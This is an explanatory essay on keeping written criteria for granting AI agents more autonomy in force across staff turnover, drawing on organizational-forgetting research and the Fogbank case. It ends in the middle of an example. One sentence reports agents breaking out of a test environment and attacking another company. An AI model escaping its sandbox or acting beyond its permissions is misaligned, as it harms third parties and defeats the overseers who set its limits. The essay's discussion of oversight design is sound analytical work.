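# Keeping the criteria for AI autonomy in force after their authors leave

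## What an autonomy schedule is and how it gets lost

An autonomy schedule is a written plan for loosening the limits on an AI system as evidence about its behaviour comes in. It states which limits people may relax, what evidence they need first, who decides, and what brings the limits back. Companies that build AI agents (systems that take actions, such as editing files or making payments) increasingly promise to extend autonomy in steps like this. Engineers call the idea an autonomy ladder, progressive autonomy or earned autonomy.

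A plan of this kind often has to outlast the people who wrote it. Collecting the evidence may take years, during which authors resign, managers dissolve teams, and companies fail or change hands. Whoever controls the system afterwards inherits a set of limits and perhaps a document, but may not be able to use that document as its authors would have.

### The parts of a schedule

Suppose a software company lets a coding agent work on its website. For the first few months, an engineer reads every change before it goes live. Under the company's schedule (the numbers are invented), once the agent has made 400 changes to the help pages and engineers have had to undo no more than four of them, the head of engineering may reduce review of those pages to a random one in five changes. Engineers still read every change to the payment code, however well the agent does on the help pages. If a change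 to the help pages takes the site down, or if the company switches to a new model, engineers go back to reading every change to those pages.

This schedule has all five parts. The *constraint* is the rule that a human reads every change. The *criterion* is 400 changes with at most four undone, and the *evidence* is the log that shows whether the agent has met it. The *deciding authority* is the head of engineering. The *demotion rule* is the sentence about outages and new models. Moving the agent to sampled review is a promotion, and moving it back is a demotion.

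*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains why the approval rate is a misleading criterion for promoting an agent. The approval rate is the number of approved proposals divided by the number reviewed, while the unmodified approval rate counts only the proposals that a human approved without changes. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 proposals, fixes the same date bug in 30 of them, and then approves all 100. The approval rate is 100 percent and the unmodified rate is 70 percent, and if the company removes the reviewer, the bug goes live 30 times. The unmodified rate can also rise because the reviewer has stopped reading, so the paper adds a third measure, whether the changes turned out to be correct. A rise in both unmodified approvals and rollbacks is an argument against promotion.

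Evidence also applies only to certain settings and for a limited time. Under the scheme in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), evidence that has expired or comes from a different setting cannot support a promotion that depends on it. Results from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) do not establish how an agent will behave outside it. Skill at analysing a problem does not show that an agent can safely act on its analysis without supervision. The coding company goes back to full review when it changes models because the 400 good changes came from a different system.

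The deciding authority must be a person or group of people outside the agent's control. Formal promotion rules, such as those in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), require explicit human authorization even when the agent has a good record.

Demotion rules can work automatically. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair computer networks, with a separate level of trust for each category of fault. When failures in one category pass a threshold within a set time, the software lowers the agent's level for that category alone. Demotion can reasonably be quicker than promotion, since a wrong demotion mostly wastes reviewers' time. Large developers do restore constraints. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training after a group of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and that it tightened internal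 security in response to early evidence of a new model's hacking ability. A schedule would also specify in advance what evidence is needed to lift such restrictions.

### What developers have published

Researchers and governments now largely agree that people can relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable, partly because reviewers who face a constant stream of requests start approving them without careful review. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* recommends building trust through incremental deployment, with approval beforehand for riskier actions and review afterwards for reversible ones. Google DeepMind (2026) writes that its control system gives agents permissions according to their verified behaviour. These are statements of intent, and no one could use them alone to decide when an agent should gain or lose autonomy.

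In January 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a long description of the character and behaviour it wants from Claude, which it also uses in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists the company's obligations to the model, including a promise to "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases".

The surrounding passages give some idea of what would count as trust. The authors expect to allow Claude more independent judgment as tools for verification and sharing context improve, and to loosen their safety requirements as research on alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) matures. They want AI systems to defer to humans until humans can verify that a system's values and abilities meet "the bar" for a given set of actions. They also want trust to vary with the type of situation and the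 risk, much as the coding company separates help pages from payment code.

However, none of these passages contains a threshold, a measurement or a test. The document gives the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes, without naming an office or a committee. It explains part of this by saying that humans and AI still need to develop the techniques for telling how far to trust AI judgment. Until those techniques exist, nobody can set a threshold based on them.

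The document also has a different purpose. It is meant mainly for Claude to learn from, and it generally favors good judgment over fixed rules. But it says rules are justified when errors are severe, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments invites manipulation. The decision to loosen oversight of a powerful model seems to meet all three conditions, so by the document's own reasoning it is a good candidate for explicit criteria, either there or in another document.

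Anthropic does not appear to have added any since. On releasing the constitution, Anthropic called it a living document and promised to keep an up-to-date version online. At the end of November 2026 the online copy of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* still opened with almost exactly the January preface, and no later version has come to light. In an October interview with Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Amanda Askell, the constitution's primary author, described the present as a period of developing trust in AI models, again without criteria. (Askell also shows how mobile the authors of such documents can be, having left OpenAI in 2021 to join the group that founded Anthropic.)

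No large AI developer appears to have published a schedule with all five parts. The fuller versions come from research papers and small vendors, though some of these add little to the principle. In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) borrow the model of self-driving cars and describe four stages, from agents that only advise to full autonomy under human governance. They insist that people reduce oversight only on the basis of measurable improvement. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) similarly ties reduced oversight to validated behaviour. *Earned Autonomy*, from NeuBird AI, a company that sells agents for running software systems, has four levels, from read-only diagnosis to acting alone within set policies. IT Brief New Zealand reported that an agent under this scheme cannot raise its own level, and that operators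 should withdraw its write permissions if confidence falls.

The most detailed ladder for coding agents is in *Soei* (2026), which has five levels:

- At the lowest level the agent only suggests code, and a human applies every change.
- Next, it edits files in a workspace under human approval.
- Then it edits without step-by-step approval, and the human looks only at claims that are unverified or in dispute.
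- At the fourth level it runs sessions and sub-agents that build on each other's work, and the human samples.
- At the top it merges and deploys code within a policy, and the human sets the policy and reviews the audit.

Each level above the lowest has its own evidence requirements, and the agent drops back automatically if a measure crosses its threshold, for example after a model upgrade. This is close to a complete schedule, but two of the requirements depend on targets that each organization has to set (one measure must not exceed its target, and another must reach its own). If an engineer sets the first target at 2 percent, the reasons for choosing 2 and not 5 may exist only in that engineer's head, or in a chat thread that the company deletes after a year.

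### Four kinds of loss

A policy can be lost in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The simplest failure is a **lost record**. Someone wrote the schedule down, but nobody can find it, or people find several versions and cannot tell which was in force. Copies solve this problem if somebody outside the organization holds one and knows what it is.

With a **lost meaning**, the document survives but nobody knows how to interpret it. Even a precise-looking criterion such as "no more than four changes undone" leaves unclear whether a change counts if an engineer reversed only half of it, or reversed it for a reason unrelated to the agent. The people who wrote the criterion had a working answer, though they may not have noticed they were using one. Vaguer wording is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's present staff can understand "as trust increases" because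 they can ask each other what it means, but a stranger can't ask them. A rationale record helps with this problem, while more copies of the document do not. It contains the written reasons for each criterion, including its assumptions and the alternatives that the authors rejected.

**Lost authority** is easy to miss because all the paperwork may be in order. The schedule may name a head of engineering whose post was eliminated in a reorganization, or a safety team that management has since dissolved, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team in 2024. Everyone can agree that the agent has met or failed the criterion, but nobody is entitled to act on that. The constitution's reference to official processes has the same weakness. It works as long as Anthropic has such processes, but it gives little guidance on whose processes count if another company ends up controlling the model.

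Finally, someone may **deliberately set the schedule aside**. The record exists and people understand it, but the person in charge decides not to follow it, perhaps because a competitor has shipped something or because reviewers are expensive. This differs from losing the record, its meaning or its authority, which is organizational forgetting, the unintended loss of knowledge that an organization once had. Better documentation will not prevent a deliberate choice, but it can make the choice visible and so more awkward.

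In practice, these kinds of loss overlap. If a criterion is ambiguous, a manager who wants fewer reviews can drop the rule, and the decision can pass for an honest difference of interpretation. If the record is also gone, nobody can show that the rule existed. The events that cause these losses also tend to cause more than one kind, so the pairings below are rough.

| Event | Likeliest loss | What it looks like for the coding agent |
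|---|---|---|
| Resignation | Meaning | The engineer who chose the figure of four undone changes leaves, and nobody else knows how to count them |
| Dissolved team | Authority, later the record | No remaining manager has the power to promote or demote the agent; months later someone deletes the team's wiki |
| Bankruptcy | Record and authority together | The hosting account lapses, and an administrator sells the agent without knowing that a schedule exists |
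| Acquisition | Authority, or deliberate setting aside | The buyer applies its own rules for agents and never compares them with the old ones |

### Errors in both directions

When a constraint on an agent disappears, usually nobody has decided to remove it. The company moves the agent to one-in-five sampling, the engineer who did the sampling leaves, and nobody takes over the task. The constraint is still in force on paper, but nobody is reading the samples. Similarly, a permission can continue without anyone deciding to keep it. A setting that lets an agent deploy code stays on until somebody turns it off, even if the evidence behind it came from a model that the company retired two versions ago.

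The opposite error is to keep a constraint after the reason for it has gone. A mild version seems to be common in everyday use of AI systems, since Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists instructions written for earlier models as a topic. Askell and colleagues accept a more serious version of this risk. They acknowledge that Anthropic may restrict Claude in ways it would regret if it could better verify Claude's trustworthiness, and they treat excessive caution as a real drawback. They also present greater autonomy as something Anthropic owes the model, so if the schedule were forgotten, Anthropic would break a promise to Claude as well as underuse it.

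These errors are not equally bad, and keeping a constraint when in doubt seems right as a temporary rule, at least where a mistake could do serious or irreversible harm. As a permanent policy it is less safe than it looks. Staff will start to work around a rule that nobody can explain, and a new manager is fairly likely to remove all the unexplained rules at once eventually. Some of those rules will still have been protecting something, and the manager has no way to tell which.

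### What it means for a schedule to survive

An autonomy schedule survives only if people still understand what it means and have the authority to apply it, so keeping the document is not enough. Survival must also allow the criteria to change. Askell and colleagues expect parts of their own document to look mistaken in hindsight, and a schedule written for one generation of models will probably fit the next one badly.

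A better definition is that a schedule survives if people who never met its authors can, using only what the authors left behind, either reach the decisions the authors would have reached or change the criteria knowing what each one was for. Being able to change the criteria matters because the authors may have been wrong, and a successor who can only copy their decisions will copy their mistakes too.

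A newcomer with the coding company's schedule and a log of 400 changes can tell whether the agent qualifies for sampling, though they would have some trouble with the half-reversed changes. But two careful people who read the constitution's passages on autonomy and a year of Claude's work could disagree about whether Claude may now merge code without review, and nothing in those passages would settle who was right.

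The test does not require successors to be wise or even cautious. A buyer who reads the reasons for the one-in-five rule, disagrees, and replaces the rule in writing has changed the schedule knowingly, and others can dispute that decision. If the buyer stops sampling but leaves the written rule unchanged, the schedule has not survived.

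## What organizations forget when people leave

When the engineer who set the limit of four undone changes resigns, the coding company keeps some of what that engineer knew. It still has the log, the reviewers still have their habits, and a colleague may remember an argument about half-reversed changes. How much the departure harms the company depends a good deal on where it kept the knowledge.

### Where an organization keeps what it knows

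In 1991, James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson drew up the standard list of places where organizational memory is kept. They defined this memory as stored information from an organization's history that may affect how its members interpret events and make decisions (cited in Sune and Fernandez, 2009, *Organizational Forgetting in Higher Education*). They named five stores inside the organization: individuals, culture (the shared ways in which members see problems), routines for turning inputs into outputs, the structure of roles, and the physical layout of the workplace. The sixth store is outside the organization and consists of archives held by others, including former employees.

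Every part of an autonomy schedule sits in at least one of these stores. For the coding company, the arrangement might look like this:

| Store | Part of the schedule | What could empty the store |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | The meaning of the criterion: what counts as an undone change, and why the limit is four | The engineer resigns |
| Culture | The shared view that sending an agent back to full review is normal and needs no apology | A new manager, or a wave of new staff |
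| Routines | The constraint in daily practice (an engineer opens each change and reads it), and the steps for demotion after an outage | Nobody carries out the steps for some months |
| Structure | The deciding authority, which belongs to the post of head of engineering | A reorganization abolishes the post |
| Workplace layout | Early evidence for demotion: reviewers sit near the support staff and hear about outages at once | An office move, or a switch to remote work |
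| Outside archives | A copy of the evidence log with a customer or auditor, and the former engineer's own memory | The contract ends, or the engineer stops answering |

The list has no separate store for a company's own files, where the written schedule and the log of 400 changes would normally be. Mariano, in *Mitigating the Disruptive Consequences of Knowledge Loss in Organizational Settings*, gives several ways files fail, drawn from the research literature: someone removes a central repository, a technical fault blocks access to it, or staff stop using it because they can't find anything. Mariano also notes that people tend to make knowledge more general when they write it down, and lose the know-how that belonged to particular situations. If an engineer with a dozen awkward cases in mind writes only "changes undone", the record leaves out most of those cases.

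### How fast experience fades

Economists have tried to measure forgetting, mostly in factories, where experience shows up as fewer hours of work for each unit. Their standard model is one line long:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the firm's stock of useful experience in month t, and K(t−1) is the stock one month earlier. q(t) is the experience gained during the month, which researchers usually count in units produced. λ (lambda) is the retention rate, the share of last month's stock that is still useful now. If λ is 1, the firm forgets nothing and K is everything it has ever made. If λ is below 1, recent work counts for more than old work.

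Two consequences follow. When production stops, q is zero, and after n months the firm has λⁿ of its original stock. When production continues at a steady rate, the stock does not grow forever but levels off at q/(1−λ), the point where each month's forgetting cancels each month's learning. Small differences in λ have large effects on both:

| Monthly retention (λ) | Left after a year without production | Time to lose half | Ceiling at steady output |
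|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | 2.4 months | 4 months' output |
| 0.95 | 54% | 13.5 months | 20 months' output |
| 0.96 | 61% | 17 months | 25 months' output |
| 1.00 | 100% | never | none |

The first two rows roughly represent the two sides of a dispute about the same shipyards. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War, and found that knowledge decayed quickly, with a monthly retention of around 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped work for a year would have had to start almost from scratch. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to primary sources in the National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships being built. Thompson's estimates of forgetting were much smaller, and he concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".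 César Hidalgo, whom the blogger kingcnut quotes in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts the monthly loss at 15 to 25 percent in the first study and 3 to 6 percent in the second. The 0.95 row, a loss of 5 percent a month, falls within the second range.

Better data on one of the best-known cases in this literature changed the estimate of how much was forgotten from "nearly everything within a year" to "half, or perhaps nothing", which is a reason to be wary of any single figure.

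The other famous case is Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard used Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each of the 250 TriStars it built between 1970 and 1984. Over the first 112 planes, the hours per plane followed a textbook learning curve, falling to about a sixth of what the first one took. Then they rose again, even though the total number built kept growing. A model without forgetting fits the first half of the data well but fits the full data badly. Adding a single parameter that lets experience decay removed more than three quarters of the unexplained variation.

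Benkard's preferred estimate of λ was 0.96. At that value and the estimated learning rate (doubling the stock of experience cut labour by 35 to 40 percent), a year without production would have raised the hours per plane by about 40 percent. Part of the actual rise came from a version with a shorter fuselage, which Lockheed introduced in 1978 and which shared only about 70 percent of its production tasks with the older versions.

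Benkard suspected that changes in staff were the main reason for the loss. Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and the company laid workers off in bad years and often could not rehire them. Its union contract also gave senior staff first claim on vacant posts, so one opening could lead to a chain of moves across as many as ten jobs. But the data covered planes and hours, not individual workers, so Benkard could not say how much of the loss came from departures.

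Others doubt that much was forgotten. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at the rival McDonnell Douglas. They added parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft to the model (airlines sometimes demanded parts from unfinished planes). This reduced the role of forgetting in the L-1011 figures, and they did not need forgetting to explain the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80. They also found that costs rose a little around strikes, when managers kept the line going without the ordinary workers, and then quickly returned to normal.

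Because the strikers came back, the strikes are good evidence about the effects of temporary absence but weaker evidence about permanent departure. They suggest that an organization can lose most of its workers for a while with little harm if the people who understand the process remain.

### Whether departures are to blame

The early studies mostly failed to connect forgetting to people leaving. Argote, Beckman and Epple found no effect of turnover on productivity in the shipyards. In 1995 Eric Darr, Argote and Epple studied 36 pizza stores, which kept only about 47 percent of their knowledge from one month to the next. They could not link that loss to turnover either.

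David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, explain why such a link would have been hard to see. Researchers who have data only on the firm as a whole must assume that the experience of people who left is worth as much to the firm as that of people who stayed. Adding the turnover rate to the model does not solve this, because two firms can each lose one employee in a month when one has lost its most experienced person and the other a beginner.

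David and Brachet avoided the problem by following individuals. They used records of ambulance runs to injured people in Mississippi, using about 613,000 runs from 1991 to 2005 to establish each paramedic's history. They measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital. Dispatchers send whichever crew is near and free, so experienced paramedics do not systematically get the easier calls. Looking only at whole firms, David and Brachet found that about 70 percent of experience survived from one three-month period to the next, which leaves about a quarter of it after a year.

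David and Brachet then estimated separate rates for stayers and leavers. With a full set of controls, and comparing each area with itself over time, they found that a firm kept about 77 percent of its current staff's experience per quarter and about 37 percent of the experience of those who had left. Over a year, those rates compound to roughly 35 percent and 2 percent. They concluded that turnover accounted for about twice as much forgetting as the decay of individual skill.

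Turnover probably does close to its worst damage in ambulance work, because most of what a good paramedic knows is personal skill and memory, and the company can't save the hard cases for its best crews. David and Brachet also point out that failing to record experience worsens both individual forgetting and the loss from turnover, because existing staff have nothing to refresh their memories with and new staff have nothing to consult. Staff face much the same problem when a criterion for AI autonomy has no record of its rationale.

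López and Suñé, in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, tied turnover to productivity on a line where workers cut salted codfish with a mechanical saw. They thought earlier researchers had missed the effect partly because they had spaced their observations too far apart, so they recorded who worked each shift for about a year, 225 shifts in all. The equipment, layout and supervisors stayed the same throughout. At first about three permanent employees did the cutting. When demand rose, the company brought in temporary workers, nine of them at various times, and the line grew to between six and ten people. It later shrank to five or six.

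López and Suñé counted each worker's experience in shifts on the job, up to 100, and compared the average with the line's output per hour. Productivity fell even while the line was still accumulating output. The forgetting was episodic and followed abrupt changes in who was working, which is hard to reconcile with the standard model, in which the firm loses the same share of its knowledge every month. The events that threaten an autonomy schedule, such as layoffs and acquisitions, are also abrupt, so a company would do better to check its schedule after each one than to assume a steady annual loss.

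The decline on the codfish line came mainly from dilution, though. The experienced cutters were still there, but newcomers afraid of the blade brought the average down. In López and Suñé's terms, a beginner's departure even counts as learning, because it raises the average. Their study is therefore at least as relevant to a company that triples its review team as to one that loses the person who wrote its criteria. If ten new reviewers each decide for themselves what "undone" means, the original meaning can disappear even while the engineer who chose it still works there.

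### What protects a group

Argote, Beckman and Epple suspected that the structure of the shipyards had shielded them from turnover. Rao and Argote (2006) tested this idea experimentally in *Organizational learning and forgetting*. According to Sune and Fernandez, Rao and Argote varied whether a group's members changed and whether the group had specified roles and routines. Among groups whose members changed, those with clear roles and routines performed better, but structure made no difference in groups with stable membership. Groups with stable membership also improved more than groups with turnover.

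The result for the stable groups may be the more useful one for a company trying to keep to a schedule. It means that a team can work without written roles for years with no harm until somebody leaves. A manager who judges documentation by how much it helps the present team will tend to conclude that it wastes time.

Structure can also limit learning. In a 1992 simulation by Kathleen Carley, which Sune and Fernandez also describe, teams learned faster and better than hierarchies when the new staff were novices or fitted in well. Hierarchies suffered less from turnover, partly because managers limited the damage any one analyst could do. For an autonomy schedule, retention seems worth some loss of learning, since the company wants the next head of engineering to reach the same decision as the last one, or to know why the decisions differ.

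Sune and Fernandez looked for the same protection in ordinary work, using 52 interviews about 33 replacements of lecturers or course coordinators in one university department. A new lecturer needed about four times the usual preparation in the first semester, and at least three semesters to reach the level of an expert. Replacements were less disruptive where the coordinator had standardized the course with written rules, shared materials and a fixed division of tasks, and more disruptive where each lecturer specialized in certain topics. These findings rest on the interviewees' own estimates from a single department, but they agree with the experiment.

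They also found that the coordinators held most of the knowledge. Replacing an ordinary lecturer was manageable while the coordinator remained, but replacing the coordinator brought more changes, and the course took much longer to settle down. A company that puts one office in charge of its autonomy schedule should likewise expect that office to protect the schedule when other people leave, and vacancies in the office itself to do the most damage.

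Other research supports this but adds little precision. Galan (2023), in *Knowledge loss induced by organizational member turnover*, reviewed 91 empirical studies and found fairly general agreement that losing knowledge through turnover harms organizations, though some studies found no harm. Losing tacit knowledge appears to do more damage than losing knowledge that is easy to write down. More than half the studies were purely qualitative, mostly case studies, and Galan excluded work mainly about other causes of knowledge loss. The review is a good source on how turnover causes damage but provides poor evidence of how often it does.

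For autonomy schedules, the larger limitation of all this research is that it measured productivity, in hours per plane, kilograms of fish and minutes to hospital. None of the studies tested whether people still interpreted a safety rule as originally intended. When a shipyard forgets how to build a ship, the next one takes longer and the yard notices. But a company may get no sign that it has forgotten what a criterion meant, and its output will probably go up if it stops reading the agent's changes.

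Interpretation also gets less practice than production. A factory gains experience every working day, while a company may decide on a promotion only twice a year, so in the model q(t) is zero in most months. Forgetting may therefore be faster, but nobody has measured the rate, and it would be a mistake to assume 0.75 or 0.95. The findings that seem safest to apply here are that losses come with abrupt changes in staff, and that clear roles and written routines reduce them.

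### Finding what is at risk

Before someone leaves, the organization needs to find out which parts of a schedule only that person knows. The easiest way to start is for someone to read through the schedule and list every question a newcomer would have to ask to apply it, such as whether a half-reversed change counts, when the site is "down", and which files belong to the payment code. Beside each question, they write the names of everyone who can answer it.

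People are poor judges of what their colleagues know, so it helps to ask each of the named people separately how they would decide a borderline case. If their answers differ, the company has found an ambiguity while it can still ask the author about it.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, developed a simple way to rank such risks when many of its experienced staff were nearing retirement. The International Atomic Energy Agency has published the method for nuclear operators. A manager gives each position two scores from 1 to 5. The first rates how soon the holder is likely to leave, with 5 meaning within about a year. The second rates how hard the knowledge would be to replace, with 5 meaning that it is critical, unwritten and known to nobody else who is available. The manager multiplies the two scores, and a position that reaches 20 or more needs immediate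 action.

For an autonomy schedule it makes sense to score each question instead of each position. Suppose the engineer who set the limit of four has given notice, which is a 5 for departure. That engineer is the only person who can say with confidence whether a half-reversed change counts as undone, but a colleague remembers how they settled a few of the cases, so replacement is a 4. The score is 20, and the company should begin a handover now. Other questions from the same schedule might come out as follows (all the scores are invented):

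| Question | Who can answer it | Departure | Replacement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a half-reversed change count as undone? | The departing engineer, and in part a colleague | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Why is the limit four and not eight? | The departing engineer only | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| When is the site "down"? | Two operations staff, with a current written procedure | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Which files count as payment code? | The lead payments engineer, who has no plans to leave | 1 | 5 | 5 |

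A weakness of the method is that it gives the question in the last row the lowest score in the table, even though only one person knows which files count as payment code and the company could not apply its strictest constraint without that person. The low score might be acceptable in a power company, which can predict retirements years ahead from age and length of service, but software engineers resign at a few weeks' notice. An AI developer should probably give nobody less than a 3 for departure, which would raise the last row to 15, and should act on any 5 for replacement, whatever the total.

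The scores are also calculated as if people leave one at a time. If the three reviewers who know an answer all belong to one team, a single decision to dissolve that team can remove all three on the same day. A team therefore counts as one holder, and a question is well covered only if someone in another part of the company, or outside it, can also answer it.

Organizations can also lose knowledge when nobody leaves, and the scoring doesn't account for this. According to Mariano, people lose knowledge sooner when they seldom use it or see little value in it. The US nuclear weapons programme had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a warhead material, after years without producing any. In an autonomy schedule, people are most likely to forget the demotion rule, because a well-behaved agent gives them no reason to use it. An extra column can address this by recording when someone last answered each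 question in a real decision. If the entry for "how do we put the agent back under full review?" is blank or two years old, the people listed beside it may no longer know.

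## Two cases of lost technical knowledge: Fogbank and the Nimrod aircraft

The studies of factories and ambulance crews measured how fast experience fades, but they show little about what exactly is lost. Fogbank and the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft, show more, because investigators examined both in detail after things had gone wrong. American engineers worked from the surviving records for making Fogbank, but the material they produced did not work. The Nimrod had a full set of safety documents, but one of the aircraft caught fire in flight because of a hazard the documents did not cover.

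### How the United States relearned to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the US Navy carries on its submarines. Its composition is secret, though outside experts believe it is an aerogel, a very light solid full of gas. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it around 1990 and later dismantled the production line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to keep the W76 in service for another 20 to 30 years, and the programme required more Fogbank.

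The fullest public account of what followed is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO found that NNSA had kept few records of the 1980s process and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained.

NNSA saw the danger at the start and had a sensible plan. It would build a new plant early enough to leave two years for practice runs, relearn the process in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look into a substitute material. None of this happened as intended. The new plant opened about a year late. NNSA moved the pilot plant's money to other weapons in 2003. Work there resumed in 2004, and engineers learned that certain techniques strongly affected quality, but they did less of this work than planned. NNSA dropped the substitute early, partly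 because the Navy wanted a material with a record in nuclear tests, and partly because NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. NNSA had warned against that assumption in its review of an earlier warhead programme.

In March 2007 the engineers discovered that the final batches had problems. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby. (Accounts that give a total of $92 million count the substitute twice.) NNSA spent part of the standby money on maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble, to prevent a second loss of knowledge.

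*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, an article published the same year in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the technical explanation. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes and summarizes it. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and built a plant that met modern health and safety rules. The new process purified the material better than the old one, but a later step depended on an impurity that the old process had always left behind. Nobody had documented, tested or controlled that impurity, and apparently nobody had known that it mattered. Once the engineers had traced the fault, they worked out how much of the impurity the product needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

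The original makers had noted production failures similar to the new ones, so they had probably run into the same problem at times without finding the cause. Better record-keeping could therefore have helped only to a limited extent. Even if NNSA had interviewed every retiring engineer in 1990, it would not have learned about the impurity, because none of them knew about it. Careful measurements of old batches that worked might have revealed it. Other old warhead parts have caused a similar difficulty because their makers did not always record fabrication details that scientists later needed to predict how the parts would age.

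### The dispute over what went wrong

In its reply to GAO, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA insisted that it had not lost the recipe and that its troubles were the sort anyone should expect when starting to produce a complex material. It conceded that the retirements had made the job harder.

Arms-control analysts blamed the managers. *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009), from the same centre, cited GAO's audit as evidence that poor planning and incompetent management had "as much, if not more" to do with the problems as the lack of a trained workforce. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* went further and argued that the Los Alamos article proved NNSA had only needed to give the work some emphasis.

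All of them had something at stake. NNSA was defending its competence. Supporters of new warheads and factories had been using Fogbank to argue that the country could not maintain its old weapons indefinitely, and the arms-control groups wanted to discredit that argument.

The analysts have a good case about the length of the delay. The new plant started about a year late, and the warhead was also about a year late. The manager of the W76 programme could not speed up the construction or settle a dispute over safety rules, because the people building the plant reported to a different office. But the late plant did so much damage only because NNSA had to relearn the process in it, so poor management and lost knowledge both help explain the delay.

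NNSA's claim about the recipe is also probably true in a narrow sense. Its staff did have a recipe, but the material still failed because the recipe had never included the condition that made it work. If, as the agency maintained, this is normal when a new group takes up a complex process, it is a problem for anyone who writes instructions for a successor.

The same audit describes the opposite mistake, a requirement that stayed in force after its reason had gone. While refurbishing another weapon, the B61 bomb, NNSA found that it could not reuse a certain plastic, which did not work properly under some test conditions. It spent $11 million trying to develop a better one. The tests followed military requirements from the 1960s, but the armed forces no longer used the bomb in those conditions. According to GAO, the military should have reviewed the key requirement in 2001 and 2002. The military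 took two more years to tell NNSA that the requirement was unnecessary, and another two to change it. NNSA then went back to the original plastic.

### Whether decision criteria depend on tacit knowledge

Five years before NNSA needed more Fogbank, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that weapons design depends on knowledge that people have but documents do not contain. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it without personal contact. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so documents alone cannot pass it on effectively.

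They concluded from this that if nuclear weapons design stopped, and the designers retired without training successors, the world would in an important though qualified sense have uninvented the bomb. Anyone who wanted it back would have to do something more like inventing it again than copying it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi relied on the history of weapons programmes and on designers' recollections. In an article for The Independent, they described how the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, had expected the difficulty to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

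Civilian science has similar cases. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibration dies away. No one in the West managed to repeat the result until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of that delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

Documents can preserve a lot of technical knowledge, though. NNSA relearned how to make Fogbank from historical records, mostly without the people who had first made it. This took about eight years, with help from a pilot plant and large laboratories.

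A criterion for AI autonomy seems easier to preserve than a manufacturing process because it is already in words. The coding company's engineer could settle the case of the half-reversed change by adding one sentence, and could fill most of the criterion's other gaps the same way.

The evidence for the criterion is a count of changes that were later undone, and that count depends on reviewers noticing the bad ones. An experienced reviewer may sense that a change is wrong well before being able to explain why, while a new reviewer with the same written instructions will let it through. So even an explicit criterion can depend on a tacit skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies fully to that skill but only weakly to the criterion's wording.

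Fogbank is an awkward example of their argument, because tacit knowledge is something that a person has, and no person had the knowledge about the impurity. A newcomer to an autonomy schedule may be missing all three sorts of knowledge, and each needs a different remedy:

| What the newcomer lacks | Example from the coding company | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Something the author knew but did not write down | Whether a half-reversed change counts as undone | Asking the author and adding the answer to the rationale record |
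| Something reviewers can do but not fully explain | Spotting a bad change that looks fine | Reviewing real changes beside an experienced colleague |
| Something nobody knew | That the old review tool was helping engineers catch faults | Recording working conditions and comparing results when they change |

### When the authors do not know why a criterion works

To see how the last row could happen, suppose that in the first year the company's engineers review the agent's work in a slow tool. The tool loads the finished help page before they can approve a change, so they notice broken links and misplaced pictures. Later the company buys a faster tool that displays only the altered text. The engineers now miss many of these faults, so they undo fewer changes. The agent reaches 400 changes with only two undone and qualifies for sampled review, although its work has not improved.

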